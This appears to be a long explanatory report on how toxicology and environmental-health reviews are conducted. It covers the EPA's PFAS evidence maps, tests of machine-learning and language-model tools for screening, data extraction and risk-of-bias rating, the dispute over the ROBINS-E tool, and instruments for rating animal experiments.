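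The EPA has since merged this map with its earlier PFAS maps and assessments in one online dashboard, which holds 714 animal and 657 human studies covering 214 of the 14,735 PFAS. The new map includes short-term poisoning tests on 72 PFAS but long-term tests on only 16. The EPA has used its PFAS maps to help set toxicity values for individual chemicals and to prepare a proposal that companies report their use of more than 100 PFAS.

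The new map was already out of date when it was published in April 2026, because the team had searched the databases between September and December 2022. The EPA has no plans for routine updates. The team left out papers in languages other than English, and searched directly for unpublished reports only in the European Chemicals Agency's database. The project took 16 authors from the EPA and a contractor more than three years, and they did not try to interpret the studies.

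### Ranking abstracts by machine

Shirke and colleagues used two kinds of screening software. For the first, people labeled 500 randomly chosen records as relevant or not, and a model trained on these labels estimated how likely each remaining record was to be relevant. The second kind, called active learning, trains during screening rather than in a separate stage beforehand. Two people read and label abstracts, and after each batch the software re-ranks the unread ones, with those most likely to be relevant first. It recommends stopping once it estimates that the readers have found 95% of the relevant records.

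That percentage is the recall, the share of relevant records that a search or screening finds. Shirke and colleagues regard 95% recall as comparable to human error rates. Missing one relevant record in 20 does little damage in a map of thousands of chemicals. It can matter more in a review of one question, which may have only nine studies to pool. A tenth study can then shift the estimate, as the Ohio Valley study did for PFOA.

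Recall is also hard to check. The map's first model had to pass a test on 100 more labeled records, which the team used to set its cut-off. Roughly 6% of the 48,238 records under consideration looked relevant at the next stage. If the test sample was similar, it contained about six relevant records, too few to distinguish 95% recall from 80%. The second machine-learning pass partly made up for this by sending another 1,192 records to human screeners.

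The filters still saved a lot of time. At the PFOA reviewers' pace of about 12 seconds an abstract, two people would have needed about 1,000 hours in total to read all 152,205 records, compared with about 45 hours for the 6,682 that the filters left.

### Language models as screeners

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can screen abstracts without labeled examples. Reviewers give the model the inclusion criteria and an abstract, and ask whether the abstract meets them. Nykvist and colleagues tried this on nearly 12,000 records that they had already screened by hand for a review of electric vehicle charging points. They had three OpenAI models from 2023 rate each record's probability of relevance from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with the studies that people had included after reading the full texts.

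They measured the benefit as "work saved over sampling", the share of records that people no longer have to read minus the share of relevant studies lost. The subtraction matters because skipping half the records at random would save half the reading but lose about half the relevant studies. With a cut-off of 0.5, the newest model, a version of GPT-4, lost no relevant studies and saved 55% of the work. At 0.8 it lost 4% of the relevant studies and saved 75% of the work, and at 0.9 it lost half of the relevant studies.

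Nykvist and colleagues could see where the drop came only because they already had the answers. A team starting a new review would have to choose the cut-off without those answers, which Nykvist and colleagues consider the main problem still to solve.

Tests on medical reviews show similar trade-offs. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) covers five reviews of 485 to 3,966 records each. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and cut the reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut it by up to 99%, but in the worst case found only 77% of the eligible studies. Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) reports an average recall of 84% across 515 prompts tried on open models, with a standard deviation of 17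 points.

These models are older than the ones reviewers can use now, and none of the tests involved toxicology, so the exact figures may not apply to toxicology reviews today. Reviewers will probably still have to choose between missing studies and reading more abstracts.

### Copying out the data

People often make mistakes in the next step, copying doses, group sizes and results out of the studies. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found error rates of 15% to more than 40% when one person did the copying. Adding a second, independent person reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

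*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025) compares a language model with human extractors on two health reviews. The model and the human extractors agreed on 91% of items in one review and 89% in the other. Extraction took less than 14 minutes per study when a person checked the model's output, 22 minutes less than when people worked alone. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopedic studies. Most of the errors were small omissions, such as a missing range. The models had more trouble with complicated details, and sometimes assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation.

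Toxicology data are also harder to extract because papers often give doses and results only in figures and tables. *Automated Large-Scale Extraction of Nanotoxicity Data from the Literature* (2026) describes rebuilding a tool for extracting data from nanomaterial studies so that it could read images as well as text, since the earlier version missed much of this information. No tool can recover details that researchers left out. In the PFAS map, 27 of the 115 animal studies that reviewers rated were summaries from the European Chemicals Agency, and many of these summaries got low ratings because they contained too little detail.

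### Rating the risk of bias

Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, tested a language model on a step that depends more on judgment, using the Navigation Guide's criteria. Two experienced reviewers rated 128 studies of PFAS and human health on eight points and marked the passages they relied on. The team gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the same passages and instructions, and compared its ratings with the reviewers' agreed ones.

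The model gave exactly the same rating 64.5% of the time, or about 92% if "low" and "probably low" count as agreement, and likewise "high" and "probably high". The two reviewers had agreed with each other exactly 81% of the time, and 97.5% on the looser measure.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the agreed rating was "low" in 924 of the 1,007 cases and "probably low" in another 58. A program that answered "low" every time would have scored 97.5% on the looser measure. The 25 cases that the reviewers rated "probably high" are a better test, and the model rated only 15 of them on the high side. It also gave the same rating in all five runs only 62% of the time.

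The model may still be useful as a second opinion. A PFAS specialist re-examined the 85 cases where the model and the reviewers had given opposing ratings, with access to both explanations. The specialist agreed with the reviewers in fewer than half of the cases (40), agreed with the model in 26, and chose something in between in 19. Disagreements often arose when a paper didn't mention some precaution, because the reviewers tended to assume that the researchers had taken it and the model tended not to. The model costs about 25 cents a paper, so it is a cheap way to find such cases, though Adam and colleagues conclude that it isn't ready to replace a human reviewer.

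### Can these tools clear the backlog?

The EPA's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.5 million for new methods to reduce the backlog of new chemicals and for faster use of AI in chemical evaluations, according to Bergeson & Campbell. The same request would cut the agency's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.2 billion.

The tools do best at screening, which takes about 30% to 40% of the time in a systematic review, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026). Even if software did all the screening instantly and perfectly, a review would still take 60% to 70% as long as before. Faster copying also helps, but saving 22 minutes on each of the PFOA review's 39 studies would save about 14 hours in a project that can last years.

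Most of the remaining work is expert judgment, such as choosing the comparator, deciding which confounders matter, and judging whether kidney filtration could explain a link between PFOA and smaller babies. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (2026) describes an attempt to work out a permitted daily exposure for one chemical, mainly with ChatGPT. The model helped sort and summarize the literature, but its answers varied between attempts. Some of that variation came from the software, and some came from the problem itself, on which competent experts can reach different, defensible answers.

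Faster screening would not help with most chemicals, though, because there are no studies of them to find. The EPA found none for 14,521 PFAS. Shirke and colleagues think it is not feasible to test all of these one by one in a reasonable time, and recommend grouping similar chemicals and using the tested ones to predict the effects of the untested ones.

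## Judging observational studies of people

Once reviewers have found the human studies on a substance, they judge how far each one could be wrong. The usual worry is confounding. For example, one cohort study followed a group of workers who breathed silica, a mineral dust from sand and stone, and counted who fell ill over time. Their lung cancer rate was 1.60 times that of the comparison group (95% CI 1.31 to 1.93), but this figure was not adjusted for smoking. In 2004 Kyle Steenland and Sander Greenland used partial evidence on smoking in the cohort and the known effect of smoking on lung cancer to estimate a corrected ratio of 1.43 (1.15 to 1.78).

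Steenland, Straif and colleagues used this example in *Robins-E risk of bias tool* (2025), a letter criticizing ROBINS-E (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Exposures), which Julian Higgins and colleagues published in 2024. ROBINS-E is a long form that reviewers fill in for each result, and it covers only cohort studies. Researchers at the University of Bristol, US agencies and elsewhere began developing it in 2014 by adapting ROBINS-I, a tool for studies that compare treatments without randomizing patients.

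### The imagined experiment

Reviewers using ROBINS-E rate a single result, such as the 1.60, not a whole paper. They first write down how the researchers got the result, then what the researchers were trying to measure, specifying the people, the exposure, the relevant period of exposure and the way to add up exposure over time. For silica, the last could be total dust over a career, the average level, the peak, or whether someone ever worked with it. Higgins, in *Assessing risk of bias in estimates of the effects of exposures*, described the rest of the assessment as largely a comparison of these two descriptions.

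Imagining the experiment that would have answered the question perfectly can help reviewers judge a study. For silica, researchers would randomly assign thousands of people starting work, half to dusty jobs for 20 years and half to identical jobs in clean air, and record every lung cancer. Higgins noted that the experiment "need not be feasible or ethical". Each difference between the real study and this experiment is a possible source of bias. The 2017 draft of ROBINS-E required reviewers to start from such an experiment. The 2024 form only requires them to specify the effect that the study estimates, and Higgins treats the experiment as an optional aid.

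This step is difficult because epidemiologists rarely say which period of exposure they mean. Records of a worker's current job may be a good measure of dust exposure last year but a poor measure of exposure 20 years ago, when a tumor might have started.

### Seven domains and their questions

Reviewers list the important confounders before they look at the studies. They also do a quick check on each result. If the researchers made no attempt to deal with serious confounding, or measured the exposure or the disease by an unsuitable method, the result gets the worst rating and the reviewers stop there. Otherwise they go through seven domains of bias:

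| Domain | What could go wrong in a silica study |
|---|---|
| Confounding | The workers smoked more than the comparison group |
| Measurement of exposure | Researchers guessed past dust levels from job titles |
| Selection of participants | Follow-up began years after the workers started, when some had already fallen ill and left |
| Interventions after exposure | Employers helped the most exposed workers to quit smoking, which lowered their cancer rate |
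| Missing data | One plant lost its employment records |
| Measurement of the outcome | Doctors who knew about the silica looked harder for lung cancer |
| Selection of the reported result | Researchers tried several ways of adding up dust and published the most striking |

In each domain, reviewers answer a handful of signalling questions, which are factual and meant to lead up to the judgment. The usual answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information. For some questions, reviewers choose instead between a "weak no" and a "strong no".

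*The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (2024), the official form, has four questions in the simpler version of its confounding domain. Reviewers first judge whether the researchers controlled for all the important confounders. For the uncorrected silica result, they would have to answer "no" because the researchers had not controlled for smoking. The answer is a weak no if the remaining confounding was probably not substantial, and a strong no if it probably was. The correction from 1.60 to 1.43 removed a little over a quarter of the excess, and careful reviewers could disagree about whether that is substantial.

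They then say whether the researchers measured the confounders well, and whether they adjusted for anything the exposure could have changed. Adjusting for silicosis, a scarring of the lungs that silica causes, might remove part of the effect the study was meant to find. The last question is about other signs of confounding, such as the results of negative controls. If the workers also had high rates of a disease that smoking causes and silica doesn't, they probably smoked more than the comparison group.

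Reviewers use a flow chart to turn these answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns, high risk or very high risk. For confounding, the best possible rating is "low risk of bias except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding". Reviewers do not assign a numerical score of the kind the EPA's TSCA office once used.

In every domain, reviewers also record whether the bias probably makes the exposure look harmful, makes it look beneficial, or moves the result towards or away from no effect. They then judge whether the bias is large enough, given its direction and the size of the result, to threaten the conclusion. *ROBINS-E tool* (2024), the developers' web page, lists the risk of bias, its direction and the threat to the conclusion as three separate judgments, which reviewers repeat for the whole study after finishing all seven domains.

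For the silica study, reviewers might rate confounding as high risk, predict that it exaggerates the harm, and still decide that it doesn't threaten the conclusion, because the corrected ratio of 1.43 is clearly above 1. This last judgment is the least developed part of the tool. *Assessing risk of bias in non-randomized studies of exposures* (Higgins, 2023) called it challenging and said no detailed guidance existed for it.

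A study's worst domain determines its overall risk-of-bias rating. *Bioavailability of and US Infant Exposure to Arsenic, Cadmium, Lead, Mercury*, for instance, gave each study the highest risk rating it received in any domain. A study with low risk in six domains and very high risk in one is therefore rated "very high risk" overall.

### Error that hides an effect

The direction of bias matters most when researchers have measured the exposure badly. Suppose silica multiplies the lung cancer rate by 1.6, so that 320 of 10,000 exposed workers develop the disease, compared with 200 of 10,000 unexposed workers. The company's clerks recorded the wrong exposure status for 20% of each group, without knowing who would later fall ill.

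The "exposed" pile now holds 8,000 exposed workers, with 256 cancers, and 2,000 unexposed workers, with 40. That makes 296 cancers. The "unexposed" pile holds 8,000 unexposed workers, with 160 cancers, and 2,000 exposed ones, with 64, for a total of 224. Dividing 296 by 224 gives a ratio of 1.32. The more workers the clerks misfile, the weaker the association becomes:

| Share of each group misfiled | Ratio the researchers would find |
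|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| 10% | 1.45 |
| 20% | 1.32 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

A reviewer could fairly rate a study of silica and cancer "high risk" for exposure measurement. But if the measurement error made silica look safer than it is and the study still found a raised cancer rate, the true effect is probably larger. If the study found no effect, it is weak evidence of safety.

Errors that depend on the disease are more dangerous. Suppose silica is harmless and 200 people in each group get lung cancer, but the researchers learn about exposure by asking families afterwards. If one in five families of unexposed cancer patients wrongly remembers dusty work, 40 cancers move to the exposed group, making the count 240 against 160. The researchers would find a ratio of about 1.5 when the true ratio is 1. Reviewers using ROBINS-E answer separate questions about the two kinds of error, but either kind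 can lead to the same "high risk" label.

Random error in measuring exposure doesn't always weaken an association. When researchers sort people into three or more levels of exposure, putting some people in the wrong level can raise the apparent risk in a middle group. If they assign every worker the average dust level for the job, the error may hardly change the slope of the line relating exposure to risk. In any one study, chance can also raise the estimate by more than misclassification lowers it.

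### How OHAT and the Navigation Guide differ

The two older tools are shorter, and their users are less likely to write off a study for a single fault:

| Tool | What reviewers rate | How they reach an overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation Guide | Eight points, including financial conflicts of interest | They give no overall rating to a single study |
| OHAT | Seven questions for a cohort study, from a list of 11 that also serves for animals | They sort studies into three tiers, giving most weight to confounding, exposure and outcome measurement |
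| ROBINS-E | Seven domains, with signalling questions under each | The worst domain sets the level |

Under OHAT's handbook, a study falls in the bottom tier only if it does badly on the key questions and on most of the others. The silica study's one serious fault is its handling of smoking, so it would be in the middle tier. ROBINS-E reviewers who judged the smoking problem severe would have to rate the study's overall risk of bias "high" or "very high".

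ROBINS-E handles the direction of bias better because it asks reviewers to predict it for each type of bias. OHAT and Navigation Guide reviewers can discuss direction but don't have to predict it, and in both tools a rating of "probably high" covers both errors that exaggerate harm and errors that hide it.

### The 2018 test

The first published test of ROBINS-E went badly. In *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool*, Bero, Chartres and colleagues (2018) applied the July 2017 draft to 74 studies. Sixty were cohort studies and 14 were case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people who already have a disease with those of people who don't. Forty-two studies were about dairy foods and heart disease, 24 about grains and heart disease, and eight about the heart risks of domperidone, a drug for nausea. Pairs of reviewers rated each study and then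 settled their differences.

Each paper took one to two and a half hours to assess, regardless of the reviewer's experience. The team spent more than two weeks agreeing on a list of confounders before starting on the dairy studies. They found the questions densely worded, with double negatives that made it hard to know whether to answer yes or no.

Some questions made no sense for exposures. Reviewers had to say whether participants had departed from their "intended" exposure, although nobody intends to breathe polluted air. They also had to tell confounders from "co-exposures", meaning other exposures that arrive with or after the main one. In a study of breakfast cereal, milk could be either, depending on whether participants were already drinking it when the study began. Because researchers rarely publish protocols for observational studies, reviewers mostly had to answer "not enough information"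 about selective reporting.

The reviewers usually agreed on a domain's rating but often disagreed on its signalling questions. That is awkward because the questions are supposed to show how reviewers reached their ratings.

Bero and colleagues also concluded that the overall rating did not distinguish well between stronger and weaker studies, since one serious fault counted the same as six. They cited a review of blood clots in women taking a type of contraceptive pill. The reviewers had rated every study based on large health databases at serious or critical risk of bias, partly because such databases don't record family history. A much weaker study, in which the women themselves first reported their clots, got a similar overall rating.

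This tested the users' experience of the tool. Bero and colleagues did not report how the 74 ratings were distributed or check whether studies with worse ratings gave different results, so the evidence on how well the tool separates stronger studies from weaker ones comes from the reviewers' impressions and a few examples. None of the 74 studies concerned a pollutant, though the team had piloted the tool on a study of wind turbine noise. Two members of the team, Tracey Woodruff and Patrice Sutton, had helped develop a rival method, the Navigation Guide.

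The developers fixed several of these problems. The 2024 form has no questions about intended exposures or co-exposures, and it has separate questions about random and disease-related errors in measuring exposure. It no longer covers case-control studies, where the draft had worked worst. But the worst-rated domain still sets the overall level, and reviewers still don't rate funding or conflicts of interest.

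### The 2025 letter

The ten people who signed the 2025 letter are occupational and environmental epidemiologists and exposure specialists. Nearly all had taken part in the early discussions and piloting of ROBINS-E, and the developers' web page lists eight of them as contributors. They had declined to be co-authors of the 2024 paper because the developers had not resolved their concerns.

Steenland, Straif and colleagues first object to letting a single weak domain decide a study's overall rating. Two silica studies might both lack data on smoking. In one, researchers measured dust carefully and lost track of nobody. In the other, they guessed the dust levels and lost track of a third of the workers. If reviewers rate the missing smoking data as "very high risk", both studies get the same overall label, and a review team may then drop both. Steenland and colleagues point out that the first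 study's fault might be fixable. Evidence from elsewhere about how much silica workers smoke could show that the bias is small.

They want reviewers to examine the domains of bias without giving each study an overall label. They report that reviewers who used the tool in pilot tests often reached more extreme conclusions about bias than the experts did in their own summary judgments, and took much longer than with other methods. The tool also did poorly at separating studies with minor biases from those with a potentially major bias away from no effect. These results suggest a mismatch between the tool and expert judgment, but they don't prove that the tool was wrong, because the pilot had no independent standard to show whether the experts were too lenient.

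Several objections concern the use of a randomized trial as the model. In a trial, follow-up starts when treatment starts. Many occupational cohorts start after some workers have been in the job for years, and ROBINS-E reviewers may mark them down for it. The signatories cite work suggesting that the resulting bias is small or absent. They add that a late start can be useful for studying cancer, because the most informative years usually begin a decade or more after first exposure. The form lets reviewers reduce or avoid the penalty if they judge that the effect was probably constant over the period, that the researchers corrected for the problem, or that further analyses showed it made little difference, so the size of the penalty depends on the reviewer.

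The signatories also defend researchers who try several measures of exposure and report the one that fits best. For silica, total dust may predict cancer better than peak dust, and researchers learn this by comparing them. The signatories read the tool as saying that a team that did this could get a "high risk" rating, while a team that stuck to one measure chosen in advance would automatically get "low". The form's wording is narrower, since reviewers must judge whether researchers picked a result because it was desirably large or statistically significant. Reviewers often can't tell from a published paper alone whether researchers did that or were looking for the best measure of exposure.

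Some critics of ROBINS-E think reviewers should always have to consider whether a study could have detected an effect, a check that is optional in the tool. A cohort study in which everyone breathed about the same amount of dust, or which ended after five years, may be free of bias and still be unable to detect an effect on lung cancer. They also object that a study with the best possible ROBINS-E rating would still start at "low" certainty in standard GRADE, and that reviewers who adopt the tool may leave out case-control studies because no version exists for them.

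The last point is conflict of interest. The developers reason that if money biases a study, the bias will show up in one of the seven domains. The signatories reply that the influence can be too subtle for the domains to capture. Bero and colleagues had already cited evidence from several fields that industry-funded studies tend to favor the sponsor's product even when their methods look no worse than those of other studies. This evidence is a strong argument for recording who paid, although a reviewer can't use it to work out how far to discount any particular result.

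### The developers' case

Eleven of the developers answered the letter in the same volume of the journal (Higgins, Rooney and colleagues, 2025, *Response to*). Higgins had already made the case for ROBINS-E in talks. Researchers had counted 86 tools for observational studies by 2007, and he thought none covered all the issues adequately. ROBINS-E gives reviewers a common set of questions, and readers can see from the answers why the reviewers distrusted a result.

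In these talks, Higgins described reviewers using the ratings in the next stage rather than to exclude studies. They can group studies by risk of bias, repeat the analysis without the worst ones, or compare studies with different weaknesses. Versions for case-control and cross-sectional studies were also planned or under way.

Reviewers have used ROBINS-E in different ways. *Oral Candida colonisation and cariogenic bacteria in children and adolescents* excluded no study for risk of bias and used the ratings only to interpret the results. *The association between lead exposure and crime* describes the tool as strong but slow, and so uses a shortened version and a separate table for other study designs. *Association of road traffic noise exposure with dementia or cognitive impairment* repeats the 2018 criticism that the overall rating fails to separate studies with one fault from studies with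 many, but still uses the tool because its reviewers found it more comprehensive than the conventional alternatives.

These cases show that reviewers choose whether to exclude a study, and that the tool doesn't exclude it automatically. The signatories worry about what hurried or inexpert reviewers will do with a "very high risk" label, and the developers can't settle that worry by pointing to good practice.

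### Weighing biases by size and direction

Steenland, Straif and colleagues propose that reviewers estimate the size and direction of each likely bias, and then look at the studies together. Smoking, for example, could bias a study of silica and lung cancer. Suppose smokers get lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, and 46% of the silica workers smoke, compared with 40% of the comparison group. Based on smoking alone, the comparison group's rate would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 times the rate in non-smokers, and the workers' rate would be 5.14 times. Smoking would therefore make the workers' rate 5.14 ÷ 4.6 = 1.12 times as high as the comparison group's. Adjusting an observed rate ratio of 1.60 for smoking would give 1.60 ÷ 1.12 = 1.43.

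Those smoking rates are invented to match the published correction, but the same calculation shows that smoking could explain the whole of the 1.60 only if about 71% of the workers smoked, against 40% of the comparison group. A reviewer who knows something about the workforce can judge whether that is believable. Steenland and Greenland ran a fuller version many times with a range of plausible values, which gave their corrected figure limits of 1.15 and 1.78.

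A quicker method is the E-value, the weakest link that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the disease to explain a result away. For a ratio of 1.60 it is about 2.6. Smoking multiplies lung cancer risk by far more than that, so a link between smoking and silica work somewhat weaker than 2.6 would be enough to explain the result away. The E-value alone therefore can't show whether smoking accounts for the result. The signatories mention the method as an option and acknowledge that epidemiologists disagree about its usefulness.

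Biases can also cancel out. If clerks put 10% of workers in the wrong exposure group, a true ratio of 1.60 shrinks to 1.45, and if smoking then inflates it by 12%, the researchers report about 1.62. A ROBINS-E reviewer could reasonably rate that study "high risk" in two domains, even though its estimate is nearly correct. Reviewers would rarely know the size of both errors well enough to assume they cancel.

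Triangulation means comparing studies whose biases run in opposite directions. One silica study might compare workers with the general public, who probably smoke less, so its result is likely to be too high. Another might compare dusty and less dusty jobs in the same plant, where smoking habits are similar but the dust records are poor, so its result is likely to be too low. If both find more lung cancer, neither smoking nor poor records can explain both results. Reviewers can also check whether a suspected bias has the expected effect. Virissa Lenters and colleagues did this for asbestos in 2011 and found that it looked more dangerous in studies with better exposure measurements.

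Triangulation is harder when the studies disagree, as they do on PFOA and birth weight. The blood studies probably exaggerate the link because of kidney filtration, and the Ohio Valley study probably understates it. Together they suggest a true effect between zero and Johnson and colleagues' 18.9 g. That range is wide, but using both kinds of study is more informative than setting the Ohio Valley study aside because of its "probably high" rating for exposure.

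The method also fails if every study shares the same bias, and it requires reviewers who know the subject well. Experts who decide for themselves which biases matter can bring back the faults of narrative reviews. The signatories propose fixing the list of key biases in advance. They cite the example of a review of cancer in firefighters, led by Nathan DeBono for IARC, whose team registered a protocol and chose the biases that mattered most for that job. One was medical surveillance, since firefighters who have frequent check-ups may have more cancers detected. Another was the healthy worker effect. Fire services hire fit people, which can hide a hazard when researchers compare firefighters with the public.

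*GRADE concept article* (2026), on judging bias across a body of exposure studies, acknowledges the concern that some reviewers overemphasize potential bias without assessing its impact, and so may not fully consider useful studies.

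## Judging experiments on animals

Researchers studying silica's effects on rats can decide which rats breathe it. This removes smoking, income and most of the other confounders that affect studies of workers. The remaining risks of bias come from how researchers run the experiment and what they choose to publish, and a reviewer who has only the published paper often can't tell whether either has biased the results.

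### What can go wrong

Suppose researchers give a pesticide to 50 rats, keep another 50 as controls, and examine all the livers at the end. If a technician fills the groups by hand, the slowest rats may go into the same group because they are easiest to catch, and some may be slow because they are ill. Assigning the rats at random prevents this. If all the dosed rats live on the top shelf, researchers may also blame the pesticide for an effect of heat. *SYRCLE's risk of bias tool for animal studies* (Hooijmans, Rovers and colleagues, 2014) cites measurements showing that the top of a rack can be 5°C warmer than the bottom, and small changes in temperature can alter how toxic a substance is.

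*Assessing risk of bias in toxicological studies* (Hartung, Hoffmann and Whaley, 2025) points out that a pathologist who knows which rats got the pesticide may look harder for damage in their livers, and so find more of it. Losing animals usually makes the pesticide look safer than it is, for example when the rats with the worst livers die early and researchers examine only the survivors. Selective reporting distorts the literature as a whole. A team that tests 20 organs at the usual 5% threshold will get one false alarm on average even if the pesticide is harmless, and publishing only that result would mislead readers.

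Counting littermates as separate animals is a statistical error. Suppose researchers dose five pregnant mice, keep five as controls, and weigh ten pups from each. They have 50 pups per group but only five mothers, and pups from one mother resemble each other. If the correlation between littermates' weights is 0.5, the 50 pups carry as much information as 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about nine, independent animals. Researchers who treat them as 50 independent animals will find a statistically significant difference about 40% of the time when the chemical does nothing, instead of the intended 5%. The same problem arises when mice in one cage share dosed food.

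### How much the faults change results

The best evidence on the quality of animal experiments comes from tests of treatments rather than poisons. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* (Hirst, Howick and colleagues, 2014) combined 7,339 comparisons on roughly 123,000 animals from 31 systematic reviews, 20 of which were about stroke. Only 29% of the studies reported randomization, 35% reported blinded assessment of outcomes, and 15% reported concealing the allocation, so that whoever assigned the animals could not foresee which group came next.

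Studies that reported randomization found effects 0.07 standard deviations smaller (95% CI 0.02 to 0.12) than studies that didn't. Concealment made a difference of 0.04, which could be chance, and blinding made almost none overall. But blinding reduced the effect by 0.06 when researchers were scoring animals' behavior, and made no significant difference when they were measuring the volume of dead brain tissue, where there is less room for judgment.

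These averages are small, but individual reviews differ widely in both directions. Randomized studies found smaller effects in a review of emergency medicine (by 0.68) and larger ones in a review of estrogen for stroke (by 0.49). Other sources give larger figures. In *Inhibition of the Nogo-pathway in experimental spinal cord injury*, a meta-analysis of 76 experimental treatments, the effect was 37% smaller in studies that reported randomization. *Stop Fooling Yourself!*, an article on confirmation bias, cites a meta-analysis of multiple sclerosis models in which the average effect was twice as large without randomization and about 40% larger without blinding. But Hirst and colleagues found a difference of only 0.01 for either fault in a review of multiple sclerosis models with 3,190 comparisons.

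All these figures compare studies that reported a precaution with studies that didn't, and the two sets may differ in other ways. The figures also can't be used to correct the results of toxicity studies. Hartung and colleagues argue that bias tends to favor the result researchers expect or want. People testing a stroke drug usually hope it works, but a toxicologist may hope either to find a hazard or to clear a product.

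### Four instruments

Reviewers have several tools for rating animal studies:

| Tool | What reviewers rate | If the paper omits a detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klimisch categories (1997) | Reporting and compliance with official test guidelines | The study may become "not assignable" | One of four reliability categories |
| SciRAP (2014) | 30 criteria for reporting and 18 for methods | "Not determined" | A color profile and a score from 0 to 100 |
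| SYRCLE (2014) | Ten sources of bias | "Unclear" | A rating for each item, with no total |
| OHAT (2015, updated 2019) | Nine questions about bias | "Probably high" risk | A rating for each question, and sometimes a tier for the study |

The toxicologist H.-J. Klimisch and two colleagues devised the oldest of these, and European regulators adopted it widely. Reviewers sort studies into "reliable without restrictions", "reliable with restrictions", "not reliable" and "not assignable". They give more weight to studies that followed standard test guidelines and good laboratory practice, a set of rules on procedures and record-keeping. Companies usually follow both when testing a product for regulators, but university researchers seldom do. WHO objects that a study can meet every regulatory standard and still have serious biases, and recommends newer methods for systematic reviews.

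SciRAP (Science in Risk Assessment and Policy) is a Swedish-led attempt to make such judgments more explicit without automatically favoring studies that follow official guidelines. Its developers don't want anyone to judge a study by its score alone, but some reviewers do. *Assessment of the endocrine disrupting properties of bisphenol AF* counted studies with at least 75 points for methods as reliable and those below 60 as not reliable. *Assessment of endocrine disruptive properties of PFOS* converted the scores into Klimisch categories.

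SYRCLE, a Dutch center for systematic reviews of animal experiments, adapted its risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane's tool for clinical trials. Five of the ten items come straight from Cochrane. The additions include random placement of cages and random selection of animals for measurement. Random selection matters because many body functions vary with the time of day. A single "no" to a relevant question gives that item a "high risk" rating.

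The National Toxicology Program's *Handbook for Conducting a Literature-Based Health Assessment Using OHAT Approach* (2019) sets out OHAT's nine questions for animal experiments. They cover randomization, allocation concealment, identical conditions across groups, blinding of staff, missing data, the quality of the exposure and outcome measurements, unreported outcomes, and any other threat to validity. For each question, reviewers rate the risk of bias as "definitely low", "probably low", "probably high" or "definitely high", using "definitely" when the evidence is direct and "probably" when it is indirect.

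### One mouse study under two tools

WHO reproduces OHAT's ratings of a 2008 study, by DeWitt and colleagues, of mice that drank water containing PFOA. The researchers measured the animals' antibodies, among other things. Applying SYRCLE's instructions to the same facts gives some different answers:

| What happened | OHAT's rating | Rating under SYRCLE's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers filled the cages in order, then moved mice until the groups' weights matched | Probably low | High for allocation, which had no random step, but low for similarity of the groups |
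| Nobody concealed the allocation | Probably high | High |
| Staff knew the doses during the experiment | Probably high | High |
| All but the head of the laboratory were blind to dose when measuring antibodies | Probably low | Low, unless the head's knowledge could have influenced the measurements |
| The tables and figures did not give the number of mice | Probably low, since the data appeared complete | Unclear |
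| Mice got PFOA through their drinking water | Definitely low for "other threats" | Unclear until reviewers know whether mice sharing a bottle counted as separate animals |

The largest difference is on randomization. OHAT's reviewers accepted that balancing the groups by weight was nearly as good as a random draw. This is a reasonable judgment about mice of one strain, but SYRCLE's instructions hardly allow it.

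The ratings also depended on what researchers told OHAT's reviewers in letters. The paper did not report whether the people measuring antibodies knew which dose each animal had received, so the reviewers wrote to ask and got an answer. If nobody had replied, the missing information would have counted against the study.

### Agreement between reviewers and between tools

Reviewers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Hooijmans and colleagues had two people rate 32 papers with SYRCLE, and kappa ranged from 0.59, for blinding of the people measuring outcomes, to 1.0. Kappa could be calculated for only six of the ten items, because both people had rated every paper "unclear" on the other four, which included concealment and random housing.

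Agreement was lower in a later test, reported in *The Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine in Rodents* (2026), in which three reviewers rated 14 studies in rotating pairs, using a written codebook for SYRCLE. They agreed on 61% of 140 paired judgments, but kappa was only 0.26 because chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48%. Two of the reviewers agreed well with each other (0.74) but hardly at all with the third (0.10), who was consistently more lenient. The team had discarded two earlier attempts because the reviewers' ratings were identical, a sign that somebody had copied them. Very high agreement in other reviews may also be a sign of copying.

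*Evaluating reliability and risk of bias of in vivo animal data* (Waspe, Bui and colleagues, 2020) compared two tools, SciRAP and the one the EPA developed for its IRIS assessments. Two junior researchers used both to rate nine studies of triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant. Four of the studies were on rats, two on mice, two on fish and one on hens. The team converted the SciRAP answers into IRIS's four grades: good, adequate, deficient and critically deficient.

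Grades for one aspect of a study differed by more than one step in seven cases. In five, the same reviewer gave different grades with SciRAP and the IRIS tool, and in two, the reviewers gave different grades with the IRIS tool. Both reviewers graded study D "good" on selective reporting and lost animals with SciRAP but "deficient" with the IRIS tool. The paper presented its results well but did not account for all the animals. SciRAP had no criterion for lost animals, so the missing animals did not lower its grade.

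The overall ratings of the nine studies hardly differed between tools or reviewers. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, and the team, which included developers of both tools, wrote the rules for converting one set of answers into the other. *Applying a modified systematic review and integrated assessment framework (SYRINA)*, a later review of triphenyl phosphate by another team, added criteria to SciRAP for blinding and for animals lost from the study.

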